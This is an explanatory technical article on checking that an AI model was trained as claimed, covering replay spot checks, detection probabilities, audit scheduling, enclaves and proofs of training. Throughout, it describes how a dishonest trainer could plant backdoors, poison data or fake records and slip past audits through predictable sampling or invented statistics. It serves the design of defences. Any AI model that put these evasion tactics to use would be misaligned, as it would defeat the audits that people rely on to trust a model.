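# How often to verify AI model training: every step, periodic checkpoints and spot checks, with their assurance and cost

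## What is checked in a training run, and what checking costs

Verifying AI training means checking whether a model came from the training process its maker describes, using the declared data, the agreed settings, the full number of steps and no hidden changes. The people who need to know this rarely ran the training themselves, and they usually have far less computing power than those who did.

A company might pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. It sends 100,000 examples and pays for three passes over them. Later it receives the model, or only access to it if the provider keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trusting What You Cannot See* how the provider could instead make one pass over 50,000 examples, a sixth of the work, and bill for the full job.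 The resulting model could pass rough checks and still be weaker on unusual cases. A smooth loss curve, the record of the model's error falling during training, doesn't prove that the work was done, because the provider can make one up, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit*.

In this section, the trainer is the provider, and the verifier is the client or whoever checks on the client's behalf. The two have to define an honest run before anything can be checked. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, the model's owner does this by publishing the starting model, the dataset, the training rules, the number of steps and the details needed to repeat them before the trainer begins.

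### A run as a chain of steps

Training is a long series of small updates. At each step the trainer feeds the model a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. An optimizer then turns the gradient into new weights. Most optimizers have a memory. The widely used AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state takes up twice as much room as the weights themselves. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as

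f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state and d for the batch. The same inputs and the same f give the same outputs, rounding aside. A whole run is f applied over and over, so the starting state, the order of the batches and the settings inside f together determine the final model. Checking by recomputation depends entirely on this.

Training also depends on things the formula leaves out, so Xia and colleagues save the random-number state, the schedule that usually sets the size of the updates, the optimizer's step counters and the position in the data, along with the weights and the two averages. A saved copy of all this is a checkpoint, and the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment. A verifier who restarts from a file with only the weights can end up with different weights from the original run.

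### Commitments and replay

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Publishing a checkpoint's hash therefore commits the trainer to that checkpoint, because the trainer cannot swap it later without the verifier noticing.

A Merkle tree lets the trainer commit to the many items a long run produces with a single hash. The trainer hashes each item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a checkpoint was one of 1,024 committed items, the trainer hands over the checkpoint and ten hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer posts one such root to a public ledger after every epoch, or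 pass over the data.

To replay a segment, the verifier next loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the committed batches through the agreed steps, and compares the result with what the trainer recorded. Replaying a few steps or segments picked at random is a spot check. The trainer must commit before anyone draws the sample, because a trainer who knew the sample in advance could do those segments honestly and cheat in the rest. Nguyen and colleagues take their randomness from something that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the next block on the ledger.

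Jin and colleagues argue that a client can rely on hashes the provider computed, even though a made-up checkpoint also has a valid hash, because the hashes form a chain with trustworthy ends. The provider publishes the hash of its base model before any contract exists, and the client can hash its own data. If replay shows that the first segment leads from the base model to the first checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes a sound start for the second segment, and so on to the final model. (Their scheme divides the run by layers of the network as well as by steps, but the argument is the same.) If the verifier skips a segment, later replays show only that the later states follow from whatever the provider committed at the end of that segment.

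### What a dishonest trainer might do

Xia and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues each list the ways of cheating they consider, and the lists overlap heavily. In the table, a false transition is a recorded step whose output does not follow from its declared inputs.

| Deviation | What the trainer does | What it leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | Runs fewer steps or smaller batches and bills for the full job | False transitions wherever work is missing |
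| Substituted model | Starts from a weaker model, or switches to one partway | Weights with the wrong hash or the wrong dimensions |
| Undeclared or poisoned data | Adds examples outside the agreed set | False transitions at the steps that used them |
| Altered gradients or settings | Distorts the update, the learning rate or the random seeds | False transitions at the altered steps |
| One-off edit of the weights | Changes the weights directly between two steps | As little as one false transition |
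| Fabricated record | Invents checkpoints or statistics, or rewrites them later | Segments that replay cannot reproduce, or hashes that no longer match |

The obvious motive for skipping steps or using a smaller model is to save money. People who poison data or edit weights often want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase or pattern triggers it. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who slips examples containing the trigger into the training set and removes them after training. Tests of the finished model will miss the backdoor as long as nobody else knows the trigger.

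Small deviations are hard to find because later steps can be computed correctly from a wrong starting state. If the trainer skips the update at step 51 and is honest from then on, a verifier who replays steps 61 to 65 finds no error. Xia and colleagues deliberately skipped this update in a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Replaying step 51 exposed the omission immediately, because the recomputed update changed the weights while the trainer's weights had stayed the same.

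Such checks cannot detect some harms. If the trainer declares a poisoned dataset and trains on it faithfully, every replay passes. Berghoff (2020) states in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that the method ties a model to its data, but that somebody still has to inspect the data.

### How often to record, how much to check

"Checking every step" can mean either that the trainer records evidence at every step or that the verifier recomputes every step. The first concerns the recording interval, which is the number of steps between two recorded states. The second concerns the checking rate, which is the share of the record that somebody verifies.

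How often the trainer records the weights can differ from how much of the run the verifier checks. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer records a fingerprint of the weights at every step, but the verifier replays only a random sample of steps. Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, describes a scheme called complete verification, in which the trainer commits to the initial weights, the settings and the order of the data, but records no intermediate weights. The verifier then repeats the whole run and compares the end result. This gives stronger assurance than Liu and Sharma's scheme, but the verifier has to do as much computation as a full training run.

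The recording interval still determines how much replay a single check requires. To check one step, Xia and colleagues replay training from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every 5 steps, checking a randomly chosen step takes 3 steps of replay on average, not counting any extra checks. With one every 100 steps, the same rule would take about 50. Rounding errors also build up more over long segments, as Jin and colleagues measured, which makes the final comparison less precise.

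The strictest approach is to verify every step. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct and reveal nothing else about it, can do this without replaying the training, but they require a lot of computing. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model of 1.6 billion parameters that their company, Gensyn, trained so that anyone can replay any single step on ordinary hardware. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together cover every step of the run. Less strict approaches replay random samples of steps or, less strictly still, samples of longer segments. Either can be combined with light checks in between, which are quick tests, such as a fingerprint of the weights, that do not recompute the step. The least strict approach is to examine only the finished model. Berghoff objects that the final weights permit no reliable conclusion about what happened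 during training, and that the space of possible inputs is too large for tests to find a well-made backdoor by chance.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most of these numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and so does adding another 4, but adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips split it differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that repeated runs on one device usually agree, but two chip designs need not use the same routine. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), the matrix units inside Nvidia's chips also have their own ways of adding and rounding, which are hard to reproduce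 in software. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes: when multiplying and adding, some chips round once and others twice; some chips treat the smallest numbers as zero; and different platforms draw different random numbers from the same seed. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so two honest trainers end up with different weights.

### Who bears which cost

Rounding differences between a replay and the record can be handled in two ways. The verifier can accept differences up to a set tolerance, which lets the trainer keep its usual fast arithmetic. Or the trainer can force the arithmetic into a fixed order, so that a replay on suitable hardware matches the record bit for bit. Xia and colleagues chose exact matching because a trainer might hide many small changes inside a tolerance. Jin and colleagues kept a tolerance and found that, for the attacks they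 tried, the weight changes needed to succeed were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error.

| Cost | Who bears it | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible arithmetic | Trainer | 13% to 77% more time per step (Xia and colleagues) |
| Hashing and committing | Trainer | Under 1% of step time for a small trainable part (Xia and colleagues); most of an 11% to 28% overhead when training a full 14-billion-parameter model (Jin and colleagues) |
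| Fingerprint at every step | Trainer | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) |
| Saving states | Trainer | 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples at 14 billion parameters (Jin and colleagues) |
| Replay | Verifier | About 3.6 seconds per step at 7 billion parameters (Xia and colleagues) |
| A reference run of the verifier's own | Verifier | Most of a total of 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, on very small networks (Nguyen and colleagues) |

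The two figures for hashing differ because the experiments hashed different amounts of data. Xia and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, so they had little to hash. Their figure of "under 1%" does not apply to a full training run. Jin and colleagues hashed the weights of a full model and also the intermediate values that pass between its layers at every step.

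Reproducible arithmetic added the most overhead in Xia and colleagues' work, and that overhead grew with the length of the training texts, but it may shrink. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic routines for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and stable training, and a developer that already has them for those reasons would incur little extra overhead for an audit. However, repeatability on DeepSeek's own machines is a weaker property than the agreement across different makes of chip that Donaghy and colleagues set out to achieve.

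Replaying a step takes the verifier about as long as the original training step took, so the verifier can save time only by replaying fewer steps. In the 100-step test run, the verifier drew ten targets, replayed 34 steps in all, some of them more than once, and stopped at the first false entry. This took 145 seconds, or 40 per cent of the 363 seconds spent on training. That is a lot for a spot check, but the run was very short.

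A verifier who replays a segment needs its data and weights, which the trainer may regard as trade secrets. Timing measurements don't capture this burden of disclosure. Sampling limits how much the trainer must reveal. Jin and colleagues go further and run the replay on the provider's side, inside a secure enclave (a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran), so the weights never leave the provider.

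### The 2020 proposal for partial verification

Berghoff judged in 2020 that repeating a full training run would often be too expensive for a verifier. He proposed instead that the trainer save checkpoints during the run, put them in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The verifier would later choose some of the transitions between checkpoints and recompute only those. Checking fewer transitions takes less work but makes tampering less likely to be found. In his example, the trainer has tampered with 5 of 2,500 transitions and the verifier checks 50 at random, so the tampering goes unnoticed about nine times in ten. Each checkpoint took at most 2 GB of storage for the large networks he considered, which had about 134 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's language models.

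Berghoff noted that falsifying just five transitions out of 2,500 can be a serious fraud, because the trainer also reports how many steps each transition contains and can lie about it. A transition with an ordinary declared length might conceal a far longer stretch of training on poisoned data, and only replaying that transition would reveal the lie. He suggested sampling more heavily from transitions where the weights moved unusually far, but added that the trainer would respond by falsifying the neighbouring checkpoints as well, spreading the jump over several transitions so that none stands out.

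## How the share of a run that is checked sets the chance of catching tampering

In Berghoff's example, a trainer who falsified 5 of 2,500 transitions escaped 50 random checks about nine times in ten. In general, the chance of catching tampering depends on how many segments the run has (N), how many the trainer tampered with (m) and how many the verifier replays (n). This rule assumes that replaying a tampered segment always exposes the tampering, and that the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose.

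### The detection formula

Write C(N, n) for the number of different sets of n segments that the verifier could choose from N. The trainer escapes only if all n come from the N − m honest segments, and C(N − m, n) of the sets are like that. If every set is equally likely, the verifier detects the tampering with probability

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

Multiplying the probabilities that each check misses the tampering gives the same result. The first check falls on an honest segment with probability (N − m)/N. If it does, the second also falls on an honest segment with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), because one honest segment has left the pool, and so on for all n checks. No factor is larger than 1 − m/N, so the detection probability is at least 1 − (1 − m/N)^n. This bound is close to the exact probability when the verifier checks a small part of the run.

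The verifier can also choose each segment for replay independently, with probability p. Each tampered segment escapes with probability 1 − p, and all m escape with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The number of checks varies by chance around an average of pN. With 1,000 segments and p at 5%, it usually lies between 36 and 64. If p differs between segments, as in some of Xia and colleagues' simulations, the chance that all the tampered segments escape is the product of their individual chances of escape.

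The table works through a run of 1,000 segments.

| Tampered segments | Detection with 50 random checks | Detection if each segment has a 5% chance of a check | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 99.5% | 99.4% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | about 260 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 950 |

Sampling can therefore catch widespread cheating with few checks, but it is unlikely to catch a single edit. An audit of 50 segments will almost certainly catch a trainer who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but 19 times out of 20 it will miss someone who changes the weights once to plant a backdoor.

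The number of checks needed to catch bulk cheating hardly depends on the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues also arrive at 29 checks for a run in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, and the figure would be about the same for a million segments as for a thousand. A longer run therefore needs a smaller share of its segments replayed. But a 95% chance of catching a single edit always requires replaying 95% of the segments.

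If m of a run's N segments were tampered with, a random sample of n segments contains nm/N tampered ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one cannot exceed that average. For 95% detection, the verifier needs at least 0.95 × N/m checks, and about 3 × N/m are always enough. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same bounds to the related problem of checking that a compressed model file came from the original weights. The file for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks, and if 100 of them are false, 95% detection requires between 260,000 and 810,000 checks. The paper concludes that redoing the whole conversion is better wherever it is feasible, but a verifier of training can seldom redo the whole run.

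The formula also limits what a verifier can conclude from a clean audit. If 50 checks out of 1,000 find nothing, the verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, tampering in 57 or more segments, but not in fewer. The chance of catching a trainer at least once rises over repeated jobs. A trainer who makes one hidden edit in each of 20 separate jobs, with a 5% risk of detection each time, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. This does little for someone who cares about one particular model, unless a deposit or fine makes even a 5% risk too expensive for the trainer.

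Replay sometimes misses tampering. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, a partly fabricated segment passed because the tolerance was loose. If replay exposes a tampered segment with probability q, the approximate chance of catching tampering becomes 1 − (1 − qm/N)^n.

### Scattered tampering and tampering in one block

So far this section has counted segments, but the work of verification depends on how many steps are replayed. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the verifier can replay only 500 of them. It could check 50 segments of 10 steps or 5 segments of 100 steps.

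If the trainer tampers with ten steps scattered at random over the run, the length of the replayed segments doesn't affect the chance of catching the tampering. Each tampered step has a 5% chance of being replayed, so the verifier finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the trainer tampers with only one step, the chance is 5%, again regardless of segment length.

If the trainer fabricates 1,000 steps in a row, with short segments this spoils 100 segments out of 1,000, and 50 checks detect it about 99.5% of the time. With long segments, it spoils 10 out of 100, and 5 checks detect it only 42% of the time. The verifier replays 500 steps in both cases, but short segments give it 50 chances to land inside the fabricated stretch instead of 5.

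Shorter segments require the trainer to save more states. Xia and colleagues modelled this for ten checks on a 200-step LoRA run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Saving a checkpoint after every step would take 4.8% of the training time and leave the verifier 35 seconds of replay. Saving one every 20 steps would take 0.24% and leave about 297 seconds. Saving the full state of a large model that often, instead of small LoRA checkpoints, would add much more overhead. Jin and colleagues advise clients to negotiate segment size together with the checking rate, because both affect security.

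A check on one step can cover several, because the steps replayed on the way from the last checkpoint can reveal tampering too. Xia and colleagues calculated that ten uniform draws from 200 steps have a 23% chance of landing directly on at least one of five skipped updates. With a checkpoint every five steps, the ten draws replay about 28 different steps, so the chance rises to 55% if passing through a skipped update also counts.

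### Aiming checks at the places an attack must touch

A verifier who knows what kind of tampering to look for can do better than uniform sampling. Poisoned examples, for instance, enter the model through its first layers. Jin and colleagues' blocks separate the layers, so a client worried about poisoning can check only the blocks that contain the first layers, where a changed batch won't match the hash of the agreed data.

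One example is a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. Even packed as tightly as possible, these fill at least 22 input blocks of four steps each. Checking 10% of the input blocks finds at least one poisoned block with probability 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. If the model's layers are split into eight groups, these checks cover little more than 1% of all blocks in the run. The same number of checks spread evenly over all blocks would find a poisoned block only 24% of the time.

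Targeted checks are weaker if the trainer can predict them. For example, a trainer who knows that the client checks only the first layers can edit the weights of later layers without risk. Jin and colleagues therefore want the client to keep its priorities secret and to wait until training has ended before it starts targeted checks. Even under uniform sampling, they expect a rational attacker to tamper with as few blocks as possible, which keeps m small. If the verifier's rule is predictable, the attacker also knows which few blocks to choose. Keeping some of the checks uniform gives every part of the run some chance of being checked.

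### Drawing the sample after the commitment

These probabilities hold only if the trainer fixed the record before learning which steps would be checked. In the procedure Xia and colleagues describe, the trainer finishes the run and publishes a seal, which contains the root hash of all step records and the hash of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges the seal and only then takes the next number from drand, a public source of random numbers that several organisations generate jointly so that no small group of them can predict the next one. Hashing this number together with the root hash gives the seed that determines which steps the verifier replays.

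A trainer who could make several seals after seeing the random number could keep trying until one produced a sample that missed every tampered segment. Each record includes some random padding, and changing the padding changes the root hash and therefore the sample. Against an audit with a 99.5% chance of detection, the trainer would need about 220 attempts on average to find such a seal, and each attempt takes only some hashing. The protocol therefore has to fix in advance which random number counts, and accept only one seal. Deriving the sample from the root hash alone would also be unsafe, because the trainer could then search in private for a seal whose sample misses the tampering.

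A public source of random numbers mainly serves third parties. A client auditing for its own benefit can generate the numbers on its own computer, as in Xia and colleagues' prototype, but a regulator or court may want evidence that the verifier neither favoured the trainer nor singled it out. If the numbers come from a public source and the sampling rule is registered before training, anyone can recompute the sample. This conflicts with Jin and colleagues' advice to keep the rule secret. Uniform sampling avoids the conflict, because knowing that every segment is equally likely to be checked doesn't help a trainer choose where to tamper.

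### Checking during the run or afterwards

If the verifier checks during training, it can stop a dishonest run before more money is spent, and the trainer can delete old checkpoints sooner. If the verifier waits until after the last commitment, the trainer learns nothing from the checks in time to use it, but by then the training has been fully paid for and every checkpoint must still be on disk.

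In Jin and colleagues' scheme, the provider cannot see inside the enclave that runs the client's checks, but it can see when the enclave is busy. From this it may estimate, during the run, how often the client checks and which parts of the run the client checks most. The provider could then adjust how much it tampers, or move the tampering to parts that are checked less. Jin and colleagues recommend checking after the run whenever possible. A client who must check during the run should change its sampling strategy often, or sample uniformly.

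Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, built a system that checks training during the run. It is designed for differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to leave it out. Ordinary graphics chips compute the gradients, while an enclave in the main processor keeps the model's state, adds the noise and recomputes the gradients at randomly chosen steps. This made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower on language-model tasks, whereas running everything inside the enclave made it 8 to 9 times slower.

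To decide how much checking was enough, Ge and colleagues asked how much tampering an attack needs to succeed. In the attacks they tried, forging gradients at fewer than 50 steps (under 1% of each language-model run) improved the model little or not at all and leaked no measurable extra information about individuals. If each step is independently selected for checking, a rate of about 6% gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 forged steps. This approach suits private training because the training method limits how much any one batch can affect the model. They do not claim that every attack on only a few steps is harmless, and in ordinary training a single direct edit of the weights can be enough to plant a backdoor.

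Checking during the run creates a further problem if the verifier has a fixed number of checks. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the verifier draws a fixed total of segments from the whole run, ten in the experiments. After committing each epoch, the trainer learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others to save storage. After the tenth draw, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. In a run of 25 epochs, at least one whole epoch follows the last draw in about two runs out of three. A trainer who waits until then and fabricates only what remains will never fail the spot check. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their detection formula holds only if the trainer commits the entire run before seeing any draws.

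Game theorists have studied this problem in arms control. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to inspect, while the other side can count the visits. Once the inspector has used them all, the other side can commit a violation in any remaining period without being caught. The inspector's best strategy is to visit at random, with a probability that depends on how many visits and periods remain. With one visit left and n periods to go, the inspector should visit now with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty for a caught violation divided by the gain from an undetected violation. If ten periods remain and the penalty equals the gain, the probability is 1 in 11. Even with this optimal strategy, the violator's expected gain is 9/11 of the gain from an undetected violation.

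Von Stengel also shows that the inspector does better by committing to these odds in advance. The other side then does best to comply while any visits remain, although it can violate freely after the last one. The inspector can therefore safely announce the probabilities but must keep the dates secret.

Nguyen and colleagues propose checking each training segment independently with a fixed probability. The next segment is then as likely to be checked as the first, however many checks have already happened, so the trainer can never be sure that a segment will go unchecked. The drawback is that the verifier cannot know the exact number of checks beforehand. Checking a fixed number of segments per epoch, drawn after the trainer has committed that epoch, would also work and would keep the verifier's workload steady.

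### ReplayAudit's guided sampling

Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit aims to make each check more likely to catch tampering by using figures that the trainer already reports. At every step, the trainer records the loss and the size of the weight update. After the seal, the verifier scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update size lie from the run's medians, measured in units of the typical spread. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest are drawn from all steps not yet drawn. The verifier rejects a run only when replay contradicts the record, however high the scores are.

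Concentrating checks on suspicious steps helps only if enough of the tampered steps are in the suspicious group. Xia and colleagues tampered with five steps in 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated the chance that ten checks would include at least one of them. With uniform sampling, the chance is 23%. When the trainer had multiplied the learning rate by four, three of the five steps fell into the suspicious group in each of three runs, and the chance rose to 64%. When the trainer had skipped the updates, the group contained none of the five steps in two runs, where the chance fell to 5%, and one in the third, where it was 30%. Skipped updates were probably harder to detect because the schedule used in these runs shrinks updates towards zero, so an update of size zero does not stand out.

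They then measured complete audits on a 100-step run of a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each kind of tampering, they first worked out how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of a direct hit.

| Tampering | Tampered steps in the suspicious group | Uniform sampling | Guided sampling | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ×4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 checks, 265 s | 12 checks, 135 s | −49% |
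| Learning rate ×4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 checks, 189 s | 6 checks, 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 checks, 265 s | 46 checks, 365 s | +38% |

A real verifier may not get these savings. Xia and colleagues could choose the number of checks only because they knew which steps they had tampered with. The uniform audits are also a slow baseline for such a short run. With a checkpoint every five steps, 37 separate checks replay more than 100 steps, counting repeats, which is more than the run contains. One straight pass would have checked every step in about 190 seconds, at the roughly 1.9 seconds per step that their full-coverage audits took. Sampling starts to save time when the run is much longer than the sample.

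Guided, uniform and full audits all rejected each of the three tampered runs, with one random draw per sampled audit, and all 29 complete audits of the honest run passed. In the 100-step audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues had planted a false loss and a false update size as well as the skipped update. The verifier stopped at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update of size zero but replay gave about 0.085. Uniform sampling would land directly on one of the three planted steps only 27% of the time, so one success shows that the system can catch tampering but not how often it does. In 630,000 simulated audits, the detection rates agreed closely with the formulas, which confirms the arithmetic but gives little information about how real attackers behave.

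Guided sampling is weak because the trainer reports the figures that guide it. Xia and colleagues replaced the reports at the tampered steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values. None of those steps then fell into the suspicious group, and the verifier needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of directly checking a tampered step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. Replay would expose the invented values only if the verifier happened to choose those steps. Audits of four checks or fewer are weaker still, because rounding assigns every check to the suspicious group, so tampered steps outside that group are never checked directly.

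### Varying the rate over time

A verifier might also check rarely until a warning sign appears, then more often. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling*, studied this for data stored on someone else's server. They trained a program that uses past results, delays and the server's reputation to choose, after each audit, how long to wait before the next one (1 to 14 time units) and what share of the data blocks to sample (1% to 20%).

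In their simulation, the learned schedule cost about 83% less than auditing 10% of the blocks at every time unit. It also missed corruption in only 7.5% of the audits where some was present, compared with 50.4% for the constant schedule, because damage to stored data accumulates between audits. If 5 of 1,000 blocks are corrupt, a sample of 100 finds at least one about 39% of the time. If the audit waits until 25 are corrupt, a sample of the same size succeeds more than 90% of the time. The constant schedule still found corruption much sooner, after 2.0 time units on average instead of 9.1, because it audited so much more often.

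Much of this advantage does not carry over from storage to training. A corrupt stored block stays corrupt, so any later audit can find it, but a false training step leaves no error in the segments after it. A verifier who checks only the newest segments therefore gains nothing by waiting. Waiting helps only if the trainer keeps tampering and the verifier draws each sample from the whole record so far, which requires the trainer to keep all the checkpoints.

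The simulated servers also corrupted data at a preset rate, whereas a dishonest trainer would study the checking schedule and might behave well until checks became rare. Lin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They recommend fixed limits on the wait between audits and a return to frequent audits whenever the signals are missing or unusual. The equivalent for training would be a minimum checking rate for every segment, whatever the trainer reports.

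## Proofs and secure hardware, for every step or for a sample of steps

Even with better sampling, replay requires giving the verifier the training data and weights, and nobody checks the steps outside the sample. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves can cover every step while keeping the data and weights from the verifier. Proofs rely on mathematics, but the trainer needs an enormous amount of computing to produce them. Enclaves need less computing, but the verifier must trust the company that made the chip. On most current hardware, both are too slow to cover every step of a large run, so researchers have also looked at using them on a sample.

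### Writing a training step as equations

To prove a step, the trainer writes it as a long list of equations that all hold only if each part of the calculation is right. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, do this for LoRA fine-tuning with the AdamW optimizer. Their equations cover the forward pass, in which the model turns a batch into predictions and a loss, then the backward pass, which works back through the layers to find the gradient, and finally the update. For example, the first of AdamW's two running averages must satisfy

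mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

where m is the average, g is the gradient and β₁ is a constant from the agreed settings. A trainer who skipped the update or changed β₁ could not make all the equations hold.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, which lets the verifier check such a sum without going through the equations one by one. It proves a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the trainer answers with a small polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false answer almost certainly fails when checked at a random point.

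These tests need exact arithmetic, so the equations use a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p. Results above p − 1 wrap around, starting again from 0. A model's weights are decimal numbers, which a field doesn't have, so the trainer uses fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by a fixed scale and rounding to the nearest whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the values 0.25 and 1.5 become 250 and 1,500. Their product is 375,000, and dividing by the scale gives 375, which stands for 0.375. Extra proofs show that no value grew large enough to wrap around.

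Some functions are awkward to write with only additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into probabilities. For these, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides know. The tables and the fixed-point numbers are approximations, so Akgül and colleagues accept results within a stated tolerance, and the perplexity of their fine-tuned models (a measure of error in predicting text) rose by 2% to 3%. They warn that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee, but tightening it makes the proof larger.

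### Joining the proofs of separate steps

A run of 10,000 steps would leave the verifier with 10,000 proofs. Akgül and colleagues link them by including in each proof a hash of the model before the step and a hash of the model after it. The second hash of one proof must equal the first hash of the next, so the trainer cannot drop or reorder steps.

The trainer then merges the proofs in pairs. Verifying a proof is a computation, so the trainer can write "both of these proofs are valid" as equations and prove that. The new proof replaces the two old ones. Ten rounds of merging reduce 1,024 step proofs to a single proof for the whole run. In Akgül and colleagues' experiments, the final proof was 4 to 6 MB, and the verifier checked it in under 200 milliseconds. The trainer can prove many steps at the same time, on as many machines as it can afford, but merging does not reduce the work of proving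 each step.

### What proofs of training cost

Early systems such as zkDL and Kaizen worked on models far smaller than today's language models. *Kaizen* (2024) proved full training steps for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters and took 882 seconds per step, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A later system, VeriLoRA, proves LoRA steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its paper reports 122 to 249 seconds per step, and Xia and colleagues reran the code on their own machine.

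| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | A full training step, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Akgül and colleagues (2025) | A LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens, size of base model not reported | 16.8–31.2 s, on 2 to 4 GPUs with 80 GB each | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues (2026) | A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, 7 billion parameters | 253 s, on one A100 GPU with 80 GB | 40 s |
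| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues (2026) | A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 327 s, on the same GPU | 47 s |

There has been progress since Kaizen, but less than the table suggests. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the trainer can commit to them once and prove updates only to the small added part. None of the language-model rows covers full training, in which every weight changes at every step. Liang and colleagues consider proofs of every backward pass impractical at that scale with current techniques. The low figures from Akgül and colleagues are also hard to interpret without the size of the base model.

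At 327 seconds a step, a LoRA run of 10,000 steps would take one GPU 38 days to prove. VeriLoRA puts the time to prove a step at about a thousand times the time to run it. Xia and colleagues measured a ratio of 11,100 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but that implies an ordinary step of only 23 milliseconds, which looks too fast for a model of that size. The lower ratio is therefore the safer guide.

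AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems compute with numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many small operations. The trainer must also commit to every intermediate value of the step. For one LoRA step at 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB chip only because the prover works through one layer at a time. Proving time also grows with the length of the text. At 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues needed 45 seconds for 64 tokens and 327 seconds for 2,048.

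Faster software and specialized chips may speed up proofs, but the evidence is mixed. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's forward pass, but the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because slowdowns in some parts offset speedups in others. Of the 20 hardware accelerators they reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all older image models. They see more promise in running the model itself on whole numbers that the proof can use directly, but it is not yet known whether training works well enough that way.

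VeriLoRA also shows that verifying a proof can be slow. Its verifier needed 40 seconds for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas ReplayAudit replayed a LoRA step of a model that size in about 3.6 seconds. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. Even so, a verifier who is allowed to see the weights and data has little reason to ask for a proof of a single step. Proofs are useful when the trainer must keep the weights and data secret, or when many people who do not trust one another need to check the same run.

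### What a valid proof leaves open

Like replay, a proof of training shows that the trainer followed the declared program, but not that the declared data were harmless. Akgül and colleagues label each example with its source, licence and subject, so the proof can also show that the trainer kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of medical texts. The proof doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so it still passes if someone labels a medical record as general text before the trainer commits to the data.

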